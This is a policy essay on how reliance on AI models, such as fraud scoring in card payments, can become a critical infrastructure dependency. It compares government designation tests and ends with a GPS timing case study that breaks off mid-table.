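# When dependence on AI systems becomes a critical infrastructure risk

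## What critical infrastructure is, and how dependence differs from use

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Standard examples are power grids, water works, telephone networks and hospitals. CISA's *Infrastructure Dependency Primer*, a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists sixteen such sectors in the United States and describes four of them (energy, communications, transport and water) as needed by nearly all the others. Legal definitions vary by government, but the underlying idea is that of an essential service, which people cannot safely go without for long, such as power, payments or emergency care.

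Some organisations that run essential services now use artificial intelligence (AI) models for part of their work, such as answering customers or checking transactions for fraud. A critical system can benefit from a model and still run if the model is removed, but it can also come to depend on the model to run, sometimes without anyone deciding that it should.

### What a card payment needs

When a customer taps a card at a supermarket till, the terminal sends an approval request to the bank that issued the card, and the sale can't be completed until the bank replies. *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025), a report by Finland's financial industry association, Finance Finland, lists the parties involved: the shop, the makers of the terminal and its software, the shop's payment provider, a processor that forwards messages, the card scheme (such as Visa or Mastercard)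 and the issuing bank. Many of these have subcontractors. A fault at the processor can stop the sale even when the shop's and the bank's own systems are working.

Digital payments need electricity and a working data connection. Oliver Wyman's *Open For Business*, which Visa commissioned, points out that a break in the connection is enough to disrupt payments even if every machine at either end still works. Digital payments also need cloud computing, meaning computers that a company rents over the network instead of owning. OMFIF's *Don’t kill cash* (2026), from a central banking think tank, lists large cloud failures, blackouts and telecoms faults among the events that would affect every digital form of payment.

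This chain may also include an AI model. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* scores card transactions for risk while the payment is in progress, so that the bank can refuse suspicious ones. The newer version takes under 50 milliseconds, according to the trade outlet FF News.

Since 1 July 2026, an agreement in Sweden has let most adults with a Visa or Mastercard card from a participating bank buy food, medicine and fuel while data communications are down, provided they have the physical card and remember the PIN, according to Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). Riksbank's guidance page, *Offline payments*, says the system is designed for outages of up to seven days. Finance Finland also gives a limit of roughly a week, and explains that the terminal stores each transaction and sends it when the connection returns. The card's chip can approve purchases up to a limit the bank has set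 in advance, and the bank bears any loss on them. The shop bears any loss on contactless or mobile payments.

During such a purchase, the bank cannot receive a live fraud score, but the customer still gets the groceries. Buying food by card that week therefore does not seem to depend on the fraud model, though somebody carries more risk of fraud. However, a fallback (a prepared way to keep a service going without the input it normally uses) may cover one failure but not a similar one. Finance Finland notes that approval by the chip is available only when the network connection is down. If the connection is fine and only the fraud model has failed, the offline arrangement presumably never starts, and the bank needs another plan, such as using older rules, capping the size of purchases, or refusing those it cannot check.

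### The layers beneath an AI service

The fraud score comes from layers of equipment and software that may have several owners. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, identifies at least five. Specialised chips are at the bottom. The second layer is the data centres that house the chips and the cloud services that rent out their computing power. The third is the data and the tools for handling it. The fourth is the model, a large program that its developer has trained on the data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The top layer is the application, the product that a clerk or customer sees.

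Failures in these layers would take effect at very different speeds. A halt in chip deliveries doesn't stop models that are already running, and causes problems only later, when someone needs to replace hardware or add capacity. A power fault in a data centre or a bad software update in the cloud can cut off a model in seconds. A model can also become unavailable even when all its hardware is working, because the AI provider (the company that develops the model and supplies access to it) has retired that version or closed the customer's account. All of these failures look the same to the bank, which stops receiving the score. Dependence on AI concerns the loss of the model's work, whichever layer fails.

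Ownership of the layers also matters, because two models from rival companies may run on the same cloud. A customer who bought the second model as insurance against losing the first might not know this. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon are present in most or all of the five layers, as Frost and colleagues show. OpenAI and Anthropic sell leading models but have little presence in the markets for chips and cloud services, and are building capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

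### Use, convenience and dependence

A bank uses a model without depending on it when its staff ask the model to tidy the wording of an internal newsletter. If the model vanished, the newsletter would get a little worse and no customer would notice.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in British financial firms, gives the case of a firm that uses an AI assistant for first-line customer queries but keeps a staffed contact centre that can handle the full volume. Losing the assistant would cost the firm money and probably try customers' patience, but customers would still get answers, so the assistant is a valuable convenience.

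Shelby's next example is different in kind because a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitored its payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. If the model becomes unavailable, nothing else can do the monitoring. This is dependence, the state in which a service falls below an acceptable level if an input is removed and nothing replaces it in time.

Infrastructure planners often use the word "dependence" more loosely. In CISA's primer, a dependency is any relationship of reliance that a system needs to operate. Shelby calls all the AI components in a firm's important services dependencies, then sorts them by what would happen without them. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on people or simpler software quickly enough, and "irreducible" if there is no workable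 fallback. The narrower sense of dependence avoids turning every software subscription into a national concern, but applying it requires facts about the substitute, which are harder to check than a list of suppliers.

The amount of use is a poor guide to dependence. A bank could send a model a million queries a day and manage without it, while a city's payroll might depend on another model that runs once a day. Dependence can also grow with no change to the AI. In Shelby's contact centre example, the assistant turns from a convenience into a dependence if the firm cuts its human staff below the number that the fallback requires. Shelby also argues that a model may be accurate, fair and well documented and still be a serious weak point, because those qualities do not affect what the firm does when the model is unavailable.

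### Four questions that decide dependence

Four things determine whether reliance on a model amounts to dependence and how much that matters: which service needs the model's work, how long that service can wait, what can replace the work, and who else loses it at the same time. CISA has local planners ask similar questions about water, power and supplies, such as "How long can operations be maintained without the service?"

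Dependence on AI is best assessed for each service rather than for a whole organization. A bank might use the same model to draft advertisements and screen payments, but only the payment screening affects whether people can buy food.

A service's tolerable outage is the longest interruption it can have before serious harm occurs. (UK financial regulators call their version an impact tolerance.) It is different from the speed at which the model normally works, though the two are easy to confuse. A fraud score has to arrive within a fraction of a second to be useful to the customer at the till, but the payment service can run without scores for much longer if the bank has another way to decide which payments to approve.

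Harm also builds up differently from one service to the next. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, put this into a simple model. Let *I* be the worst harm an outage can do, on a scale from 1 to 9, and let *T* be the time at which the harm peaks, on a ten-step scale that runs from 15 minutes to more than four weeks. The expected harm at step *t* is then one of:

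- slow growth: *I* raised to the power *t*/*T*
- steady growth: *I* × *t*/*T*
- rapid growth: *I* × log *t*, with the logarithm taken to base *T*

Three services might all reach the maximum harm of 9 after two weeks, which is step 8. At twelve hours, or step 4, harm has reached 3 in the service where it grows slowly, 4.5 where it grows steadily and 6 where it grows rapidly. If harm becomes serious at 5, only the third service has exceeded its tolerable outage. Operators estimate the inputs themselves, so the scores are useful for ranking the services but are not reliable to the decimal.

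Timing an outage requires knowing when it began. With AI, the start may be unclear because a model can keep answering while its answers get worse. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how wrong a model can be before they treat it as having failed.

A substitute is anything that can do the lost input's work, such as another model, older software, or people. It must be ready within the tolerable outage, handle the volume, and not depend on whatever has just failed. In the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026*, small Swedish businesses most often named cash and the mobile payment service Swish as their fallbacks if their regular internet connection failed. Swish may not meet the last condition, because it currently needs some form of internet connection too. It may help a shop whose own line is down, if a phone network still works, but not when the whole town is offline. Cash needs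 neither servers nor electricity, as OMFIF points out, but it does need people who still handle it, which is why the Riksbank asks households to pay with it regularly in normal times.

A substitute for an AI model may be adequate when one organization loses the model, but not when many lose it at once. If only one bank loses its AI provider, it can switch to a rival or hire temporary staff. If forty banks lose the same provider on the same morning, they all turn to the same rival and the same staffing agencies, so plans that would work for any one bank might be impossible to carry out together. CISA tells planners to find out whether their backup supplier is also the backup for many others, and where they stand in the queue.

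### Common-cause failure and cascade

Several services can fail together in two ways. In a common-cause failure, they all fail because of a component, supplier or weakness they share. CISA's example is gas, electricity and water lines that run along the same strip of land, where one accident can cut all three without any of them causing another to fail. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a power cut can shut down the telephone network, and the water works then stops because it controls its pumps over that network.

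AI systems can be involved in both common-cause failures and cascades. If a hospital's appointment desk and a bank's fraud team use the same model and it goes offline, they suffer a common-cause failure, even if they have never dealt with each other. In a cascade, a bank's fraud model might fail, causing the bank to refuse every card it cannot check. A pharmacy whose customers carry no cash would then stop selling medicine, even if it uses no AI itself.

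Users can share a weakness even if they rely on different AI models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes many users relying on one model from different models failing together because their developers trained them on similar data or gave them similar designs. A second supplier protects users if one model fails, but perhaps not if several fail together.

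Sharing can also increase within one company, for good reasons. Mastercard must maintain thousands of AI models to run its network, each for a particular market, use or customer, according to Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard’s new generative AI model*. The company is training one large model on billions of transactions, and Flinter, an engineer there, hopes it will cut that number substantially. The new model beat standard methods in early tests, and it might well catch more fraud, more cheaply. But a fault that would stay in one market with separate models could appear everywhere with a shared one.

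A cascading failure is less likely to reach services that are more steps away. Stergiopoulos and colleagues calculate the risk at the end of a chain by multiplying together the likelihood of each step and the harm at the last link. If a blackout has a one-in-two chance of taking down the telephone network, and that failure has a one-in-five chance of stopping the water works, the blackout has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the water works by this route. They also cite failure statistics from media reports, in which cascades were more common than expected but seldom reached services four or five steps away. Journalists may miss faint effects far down a chain. Most of the recorded cascades began in energy or in information and communications technology, which have many direct customers in other sectors. An AI model that many services call directly would be in a similar position.

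The same paper also describes escalating failures, in which one disruption makes a separate one worse or slower to repair. For example, losing a model that helps engineers find faults on a storm-damaged grid would not cause the blackout, but would make it last longer.

When several services fail at once, one failure may have led to the next in a cascade, the failures may have a common cause, or both mechanisms may be at work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore warn against inferring a cascade from the timing alone. Having suppliers who share as little as possible helps against a common cause, while a cascade calls for a buffer between one service and the next, such as a fuel tank, a battery or a terminal that can store payments for a week.

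### Attacks with AI, and the protection of data centres

Discussions of dependence on AI often also cover the risk that attackers will use AI against infrastructure. A workshop report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates this risk from failures of AI that operators have installed themselves. Shelby cites a joint statement of May 2026 in which the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned that the most advanced models already surpass skilled human practitioners in cyber capability. Such attacks threaten even a water company that uses no AI. Dependence is a separate risk because a hospital that relies on a model can lose access to it when a contract expires, without any attack. The two risks can combine when an AI-assisted attack takes down a service that relies on AI, and Shelby thinks this combination needs its own study.

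Flood walls, guards and spare generators make a data centre less likely to stop, which lowers the odds of losing the models inside it. They don't prevent a faulty update, or stop a provider from withdrawing a model when the building is undamaged. And a hospital's patients can get through the loss of a data centre without serious harm if staff can take over the model's work in time.

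## How governments decide what is critical

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "debilitating", and it doesn't address how long the incapacity lasts or whether anything could replace the lost system. Duration can change the severity of a failure, since a water works outage that is a nuisance for an hour becomes an emergency if it lasts two weeks. Officials who apply the definition therefore have to judge duration and the availability of substitutes for themselves.

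### The US test for a new sector

US agencies organise most of their protection work by sector, such as energy or water. In section 9002 of the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, to review the list of sectors. In the resulting report, DHS (2021) included a test for proposed new ones, which comes down to four questions:

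1. Is this a coherent collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function to the economy, government or society?
2. Could its disruption have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
3. Does it face risks that existing rules and governing bodies do not fully address?
4. Do the main organisations in it need a partnership beyond any they already have?

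*The Invisible Backbone*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants AI to become a sector, lists four questions for judging a proposed critical infrastructure sector. DHS splits the first question in two. CISA recommends a proposal only if the answer to every question is yes, though DHS describes the process as a deliberation among agencies and industry, "not a fixed algorithm".

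Only the question about disruption is about harm, while those about existing rules and partnerships are about whether a new sector would be useful to the people who run the system. A vital industry could therefore fail the test because its regulator already does a good job or its companies already meet often enough. If something has no sector, that is weak evidence that the country could do without it.

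### Sixteen sectors and 55 functions

The current sectors are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, healthcare, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transport, and water. Each has a lead agency, called its sector risk management agency, which supplies expertise and is the sector's main contact in the federal government. For example, the Treasury leads on financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency leads on water.

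The US government has changed what it counts as critical infrastructure at least 12 times since 1996, by the Department of Homeland Security's count. Critical manufacturing was added in 2008. Postal services and national monuments were separate categories until 2013, when the Obama administration merged them into transport and government facilities respectively. Some of these changes reflect new threats. Others seem to be mostly reorganisation, such as the 2013 merger, which was not based on a judgement that postal services had become less important.

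Many assets in a critical sector are not critical themselves. The commercial facilities sector includes hotels and shopping centres, few of which would meet the 2001 definition on their own. A single essential service can also depend on several sectors. The card payment described earlier needs a bank, a telephone network, a cloud company and a power supply, which belong to four sectors with three lead agencies.

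In April 2019, CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, which are things that government and industry do, regardless of sector. According to CISA officials, the list is meant to give a better view of how failures spread from one sector to another. The functions include conducting elections, generating electricity, clearing payments and providing positioning and timing signals. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that nine of the functions connect people and systems, nine distribute goods or energy, 24 manage something and 13 supply something.

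The 2019 definition is broader than the 2001 law's because it covers the "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" of a function, not only incapacity or destruction. A payment system that stays online but sends money to the wrong accounts would clearly count. So, presumably, would an AI model that keeps answering while its answers get worse, if a national function relied on it. But the list contains functions rather than the companies that perform them, and DHS uses it to set priorities, so contributing to a listed function doesn't give a company any duties.

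### Why space, the bioeconomy and cloud computing have no sector

In its 2021 report, DHS recommended that the government evaluate space and the bioeconomy as possible critical infrastructure sectors. The space sector would cover satellites and the ground stations that control them. The bioeconomy consists of industries that use living things or their components to make products such as medicines, fuels and crops. The secretary of homeland security can designate sectors, and then-secretary Jeh Johnson used that power in 2017 to make elections a subsector of government facilities, according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022).

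In April 2024 the White House replaced the 2013 presidential directive on infrastructure with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. The memorandum kept the same 16 sectors and adopted neither of the two suggested additions, according to *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

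Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, explains what went wrong for space in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. He calls the effort "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because every agency has to agree on which of them will lead. Agreement is unusually hard for satellites, since the Space Force, NASA, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission could each claim the lead.

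There is also an argument that existing sectors already cover space. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, discussed data centres and space-based systems as evolving parts of the communications and information technology sectors. On that view, a separate space sector would fail the questions about existing rules and partnerships. The bioeconomy probably has the same problem, since drug makers already belong to healthcare and crop developers to agriculture, but officials have explained their decision on the bioeconomy less fully.

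In 2013 President Obama ordered the Department of Homeland Security to list the infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects, but the order excluded commercial information technology, including cloud computing. Members of Congress later discussed whether to include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services in a new category, "systemically important critical infrastructure", according to PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers*. Under the proposal, operators would report cyber incidents in exchange for government help and some protection from liability. The legislators disagreed over whether the reporting should be compulsory.

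The disputes over satellites and cloud computing were about who would be in charge, what the companies would be required to do, and whether an existing sector could cover them. None of these explanations involves a finding that the United States could manage without either technology.

### Is NSM-22 still in force?

The memorandum apparently remains in force, but the agencies have paused work on it. DHS told GAO that the pause was to allow a review of infrastructure policy under a March 2025 executive order, and that it did not expect final guidance before June 2026. In a 2026 report on cybersecurity rules, GAO still cites the memorandum, together with federal law, as a source of the national cyber director's authority.

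Revoking NSM-22 would not change the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, which is in a statute. The list of sectors is easier to change because it comes from presidential policy, although the law requires the secretary to review it at least every five years (FindLaw). CISA was still using the same 16 sectors in the second half of 2026.

### The move towards particular companies

CISA has begun to focus less on sectors. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would concentrate on "crown jewels", the specific systems whose disruption would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. His examples included connections to the power grid and healthcare databases. Andersen does not regard AI itself as critical infrastructure, although some industries have asked for that label. He does think the data centres and communications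 that make it work "are probably critical".

In March 2026 Andersen had also told agencies not to stick rigidly to their assigned sectors. According to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*, he argued that whoever has the best relationship with an operator should take the lead. If agencies worked this way, the search for an owner, which held up the space sector, would matter less.

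By November 2026 CISA had a list of about 100 companies for its first round of talks on hardening their systems. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes how the agency chose them. A government working group first identified the companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then kept only those that also appeared in five to six years of intelligence about what hostile hackers seemed to value, such as the networks where they had already gained a foothold and the targets on which they spent their research budgets.

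This is a sensible way to decide which companies to meet first when the worry is an attack, but it is an incomplete measure of criticality. A company could be essential to hospitals and still miss the first round if no hostile state had shown interest in it. A faulty software update at that company would do just as much harm as a hostile one. Andersen acknowledges that the 100 are only a start because each has so many ties to other firms. He told Starks that if a port is important, CISA also needs to talk to its energy and telecoms providers.

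Talks between companies and government agencies need a setting where companies will speak frankly. Until 2025, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let them discuss weaknesses in confidence. The Trump administration abolished that framework that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The programme will run for two years at first, and the secretary can extend it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

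ANCHOR-CI has four types of council: those for a single sector, those for threats that cross sectors, those for industries that span several sectors, and those for regions. The cross-sector councils could be the most useful for AI and the cloud. An opinion piece in CyberScoop points out that a weakness in one cloud provider can harm hospitals, pipelines and banks at the same time, and that the old arrangement of separate sectors handled this badly.

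Industries used to choose their own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final say, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Hayden describes this as a power to add individual companies to existing sectors. An added company would probably get a seat on a council rather than a legal status, but a cloud or AI company could get that seat without anyone creating a new sector for it.

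It is less certain that companies will disclose much. DHS exempted the councils from the federal law on open meetings, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. FDD's brief says that ANCHOR-CI preserves the old council's legal protections, but *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water industry's threat-sharing body, says that the liability protections are missing. If WaterISAC is right, an operator might hesitate to admit that it has no fallback for a failed supplier, which CISA would need to know.

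### The tests in Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 is more explicit about what makes a loss serious. Governments have to identify individual organisations, called critical entities, in 11 sectors. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service in the country, has its critical infrastructure there, and an incident would have a "significant disruptive effect" on that service or on others that depend on it. To judge the effect, governments must consider:

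- how many users rely on the service
- how far other sectors depend on it
- how severe the effects of an incident could be and how long they could last
- the organisation's market share
- the area an incident could affect, including across borders
- how important the organisation is to keeping up a sufficient level of service, given the alternatives

These criteria can conflict. Suppose a city has four hospitals, each serving 300,000 people, and an island has one, serving 20,000. Each city hospital ranks higher by number of users. But if one of them closes, ambulances can drive to the other three, while the islanders may have to wait for a boat or a helicopter if theirs closes. The directive requires governments to allow for the isolation of islands, remote regions and mountains. But it does not set weights for the criteria or EU-wide thresholds, so two governments could reach different answers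 about the same hospital.

Space is one of the directive's sectors, and cloud and data centre services come under another, digital infrastructure. The EU thus settled by legislation what US agencies could not settle among themselves. (Other EU laws contain most of the duties for digital infrastructure.)

The British government's definition of critical national infrastructure is closer to the American one. It covers assets, systems, networks and processes, and the essential workers who operate them, whose loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Including "compromise" extends the definition to systems that still run but that nobody can trust. The definition is unusual in covering workers, which is useful here because people often take over when a machine fails. Britain also counts space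 as a critical sector, and it added data centres in September 2024.

Britain's 2018 cybersecurity regulations for essential services use numerical thresholds to determine which providers they cover. A water supplier, for example, is generally covered if it serves at least 200,000 people. This threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish a supplier whose neighbour can pipe in water from one whose customers have no other source.

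Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 defines many types of critical asset, often with a size threshold. A water system qualifies if it has at least 100,000 connections, and an electricity network if it has at least 100,000 customers. A hospital of any size qualifies if it has a general intensive care unit. The rules for commercial data storage and processing may be the most relevant to AI. These assets can qualify because of whom they serve, even if the provider is small. The asset must be used wholly or mainly for customers such as governments or operators of other critical assets, and the provider must know that it has such a customer. If the customer is an operator, the service must also involve business-critical data.

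### Tests for suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in assessing suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), regulators can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, which brings it under their direct oversight. They consider how widely a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its client firms are, how much those firms rely on it for critical or important functions (including through subcontractors), and how hard it would be to replace.

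A 2024 European Commission regulation turns these criteria into indicators, two of which have a 10% minimum. The first is the share of EU financial firms of a given type, such as banks or insurers, that use the supplier for critical or important functions. The second is those firms' share of the total assets held by firms of that type. A supplier that served 30 of 400 insurers in this way would reach only 7.5% on the first indicator, but it would meet the second minimum if those 30 held 40% of all insurers' assets.

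Of these laws, DORA covers the replacement of suppliers in the most detail. Regulators have to consider whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones, given the number of suppliers in the market and any proprietary technology. They must also consider how difficult it would be to move data and work elsewhere, including the cost and the time. A bank that uses a model through a standard interface might be able to switch quickly, but one that has spent two years adapting its systems to a particular model could need much longer, even if a rival's model is equally good. In November 2025 the European regulators published their first list of critical suppliers. Its 19 companies included the largest cloud providers but none that mainly develops AI models.

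In Britain, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in" the UK financial system. The statute directs the Treasury to consider how much the services matter to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. The statute does not list how easily firms could replace the supplier, but the financial regulators, who advise the Treasury, consider this under their own policy.

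The number of users is one criterion in the EU's AI Act for classifying general-purpose AI models as models "with systemic risk". Under Annex XIII, the Commission should consider factors including a model's size, training data, computing power, abilities, number of registered end users and reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on that market because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Separately, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

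The category is mainly for models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon. A count of business users is reasonable for that purpose, because a dangerous flaw in a popular model reaches many places, but it is a poor measure of dependence.

Suppose one AI provider sells a writing assistant to 12,000 European companies, all of which could manage without it. Another sells a model that 60 ambulance services use to decide which vehicle to send. The ambulance services could manage for four hours without the model but would need three months to install a replacement. Only the writing assistant passes the threshold of 10,000 business users. Neither DORA nor the UK regime would apply, since neither provider serves financial firms. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive might cover the ambulance services, but it would not normally cover their supplier.

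Losing the dispatch model is dangerous because the service can tolerate only a four-hour outage, while replacing the model takes three months. DORA's criteria include the time needed to switch suppliers, and the directive's criteria include how long the harm could last, but none of the tests requires anyone to compare the replacement time with the tolerable outage.

| Test | What it counts or weighs | Substitutes | Time |
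|---|---|---|---|
| US definition, 2001 | Severity of harm, with no number | No | No |
| US test for a new sector | Severity of harm, gaps in existing rules, benefit from coordination | No | No |
| CISA's company list, 2026 | Importance of functions, hostile interest | Not among the criteria Andersen described | Not among the criteria Andersen described |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Users, dependent sectors, severity, market share, area | Yes | How long the harm could last |
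| UK definition | Severity of harm, with no number | No | No |
| Australia's 2018 Act | Often customers or connections; for data companies, whom they serve | No | No |
| DORA | Number, assets and importance of client firms | Yes | Time needed to switch supplier |
| UK critical third parties | Importance of services, number and type of client firms | In the regulators' policy, not in the statute | Not in the statute |
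| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Users, model size, computing power, abilities | No | No |

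## GPS: how an optional signal became one that other systems need

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a fleet of about 30 satellites that the US military runs and anyone can use for free. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver measures how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive, then uses this to calculate its distance from each satellite and its own position. The clocks have to be accurate because an error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) would put a distance off by about 300 metres. A GPS receiver is therefore also a very good clock, and many organisations buy one only to keep time.

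### What other systems do with the time

Mobile phone base stations need to agree on the time so that they can pass a moving caller from one to the next. One common type of 4G station has a tolerance of 3 to 10 microseconds, according to *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for the US standards agency NIST.

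Power companies use GPS time to compare electrical waves at distant points on the grid 30 to 120 times a second, which helps them locate faults. These measurements need to be timed to within about a microsecond. Stock exchanges and trading firms use GPS to timestamp each transaction, as financial regulations require.

Not all of these uses amount to dependence. None of the grid experts RTI interviewed said that utilities used the GPS-based measurements for real-time control. An older monitoring system still did that job and could keep the grid running without GPS, although engineers would take longer to find faults. Most exchanges and large trading firms had their own atomic clocks. Phone networks were more vulnerable to losing GPS because of choices made decades earlier.

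### How the phone companies came to rely on GPS

Until the 1980s, AT&T synchronised the US telephone network from one group of caesium atomic clocks in Hillsboro, Missouri. The government broke up the company in 1984, and the new regional companies did not want to get their timing from a competitor. According to O'Connor and colleagues, three technologies met the industry's new timing standard: caesium clocks, GPS, and Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters built for ships.

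In the 1990s a caesium clock cost $40,000 to $60,000, while a high-quality GPS receiver cost about $10,000. Loran-C was affordable too, but it didn't cover the whole country until 1990, and by 1994 the government's commitment to it was in doubt. Most companies chose GPS. One expert told RTI, in effect, that the industry hadn't needed GPS but used it because it was available and cheap.

Receivers then became cheaper still, and manufacturers built them into other equipment, from tractors to phone masts. By the end of 2016 the United States had more than 300,000 wireless base stations. Because there were so many, operators kept costs down by giving most of them fairly poor backup clocks. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, point out that many critical sectors depend on satellite navigation without knowing it. (GNSS, or global navigation satellite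 systems, is the general term for GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts.)

### The 2001 warning and the end of Loran-C

In May 1998 a presidential directive required the US Department of Transportation to study how far transport relied on GPS. The department's Volpe Center did the study, but security concerns delayed its publication for many months, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001). The report came out on 10 September 2001. It found that GPS disruptions could affect every mode of transport and recommended a backup, a warning system or an operating procedure for each safety-critical use, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The department's action plan included finishing a review of whether the country needed Loran-C in the long term, according to the rail union BLET.

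In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security chose eLoran, an upgraded version of Loran-C, as the national backup for GPS. The next administration cancelled the whole Loran programme, expecting to save $190 million over five years, and the Coast Guard switched off Loran-C in February 2010 (O’Connor and colleagues date the closure to 2007). A few phone companies had argued for keeping Loran-C because it was their backup.

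O'Connor and colleagues judge that modern wireless networks need better timing than Loran-C, the old substitute for GPS, could supply, so switching it back on would no longer be enough. Engineers had designed 4G around the accuracy of GPS, so Loran-C would have become inadequate even if the Coast Guard had kept it running.

### The timing fault of January 2016

GPS counts seconds continuously from January 1980. Civil time, known as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), occasionally adds a leap second to stay in step with the Earth's rotation. The satellites therefore broadcast a correction that converts GPS time to UTC.

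On 25 January 2016 the US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite. This triggered a fault in the ground software, according to an Air Force statement in *GPS Anomaly* (2016), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS. The ground system began sending the satellites an invalid correction.

Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, reconstruct the error. A receiver calculates the difference between GPS time and UTC as:

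*L* + *A*₀ + *A*₁ × *t*

Here *L* is the number of leap seconds (17 at the time), *A*₀ is a small fixed offset, *A*₁ is the rate at which the offset drifts, and *t* is the time since the correction's reference date. The faulty correction had a reference date of 11 May 2014, 625 days (54 million seconds) before the error. Its *A*₀ was −13.70 microseconds. Its drift rate, about 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds per second, added back 0.67 microseconds over that time, so the total error was about −13.0 microseconds. The correct offset, excluding leap seconds, was about −0.002 microseconds.

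The first satellite broadcast the faulty correction at 23:26 UTC on 25 January, and the last one stopped at 13:11 the next day, nearly 14 hours later. Fifteen satellites, half of those available, sent it at some point. The operators learned of the problem only when users complained. The Air Force confirmed it at 07:49, three minutes after the fifteenth satellite started broadcasting the faulty correction, and the first repaired satellite returned to service almost four hours after that.

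Drivers, ships and aircraft could still navigate, because receivers calculate position from GPS time and don't need UTC. A 13-microsecond error in that calculation would have put distance measurements off by about four kilometres. The anomaly instead affected precise timing receivers. *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of affected clocks at many thousands. GPS World's *World dodges GPS bullet* describes repeated alarms and lost sleep for the people who maintained this equipment, but no mass sell-off in the financial markets.

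Kovach and colleagues credit receivers that checked the correction's date. Under the public GPS specification, a correction is normally valid for six days, so this one had expired in May 2014, and well-designed receivers rejected it. Throughout the fault, every user could also receive a correct version from at least one other satellite.

Backup clocks probably helped as well. When a timing device loses GPS or rejects its signal, it can go into holdover, keeping time with its own oscillator. The experts RTI consulted thought that most wireless base stations could do this for 24 hours without trouble, which is longer than the fault lasted. But holdover works only if the device detects the fault. A receiver that accepted the faulty correction could have set an accurate backup clock to the wrong time.

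### What losing the signal would cost

O'Connor and colleagues also estimated that a 30-day GPS failure would cost the US private sector about $30 billion, or $1 billion a day, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion. An outage in the spring planting season could add $15 billion. They assumed that Loran would be unavailable and that other countries' satellites would fail too, so users would have only their existing backup clocks and older ways of working. Many devices can now use European, Russian or Chinese signals, so the loss of GPS alone would presumably cost less.

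The study separately estimated how much GPS had benefited each industry, compared with the technology that the industry would otherwise have used. The two results can be very different:

| Sector | Benefit of GPS up to 2017 | Loss in a 30-day outage | Main fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping, fishing and boating | Negligible | $10.4 billion | Other instruments and older methods |
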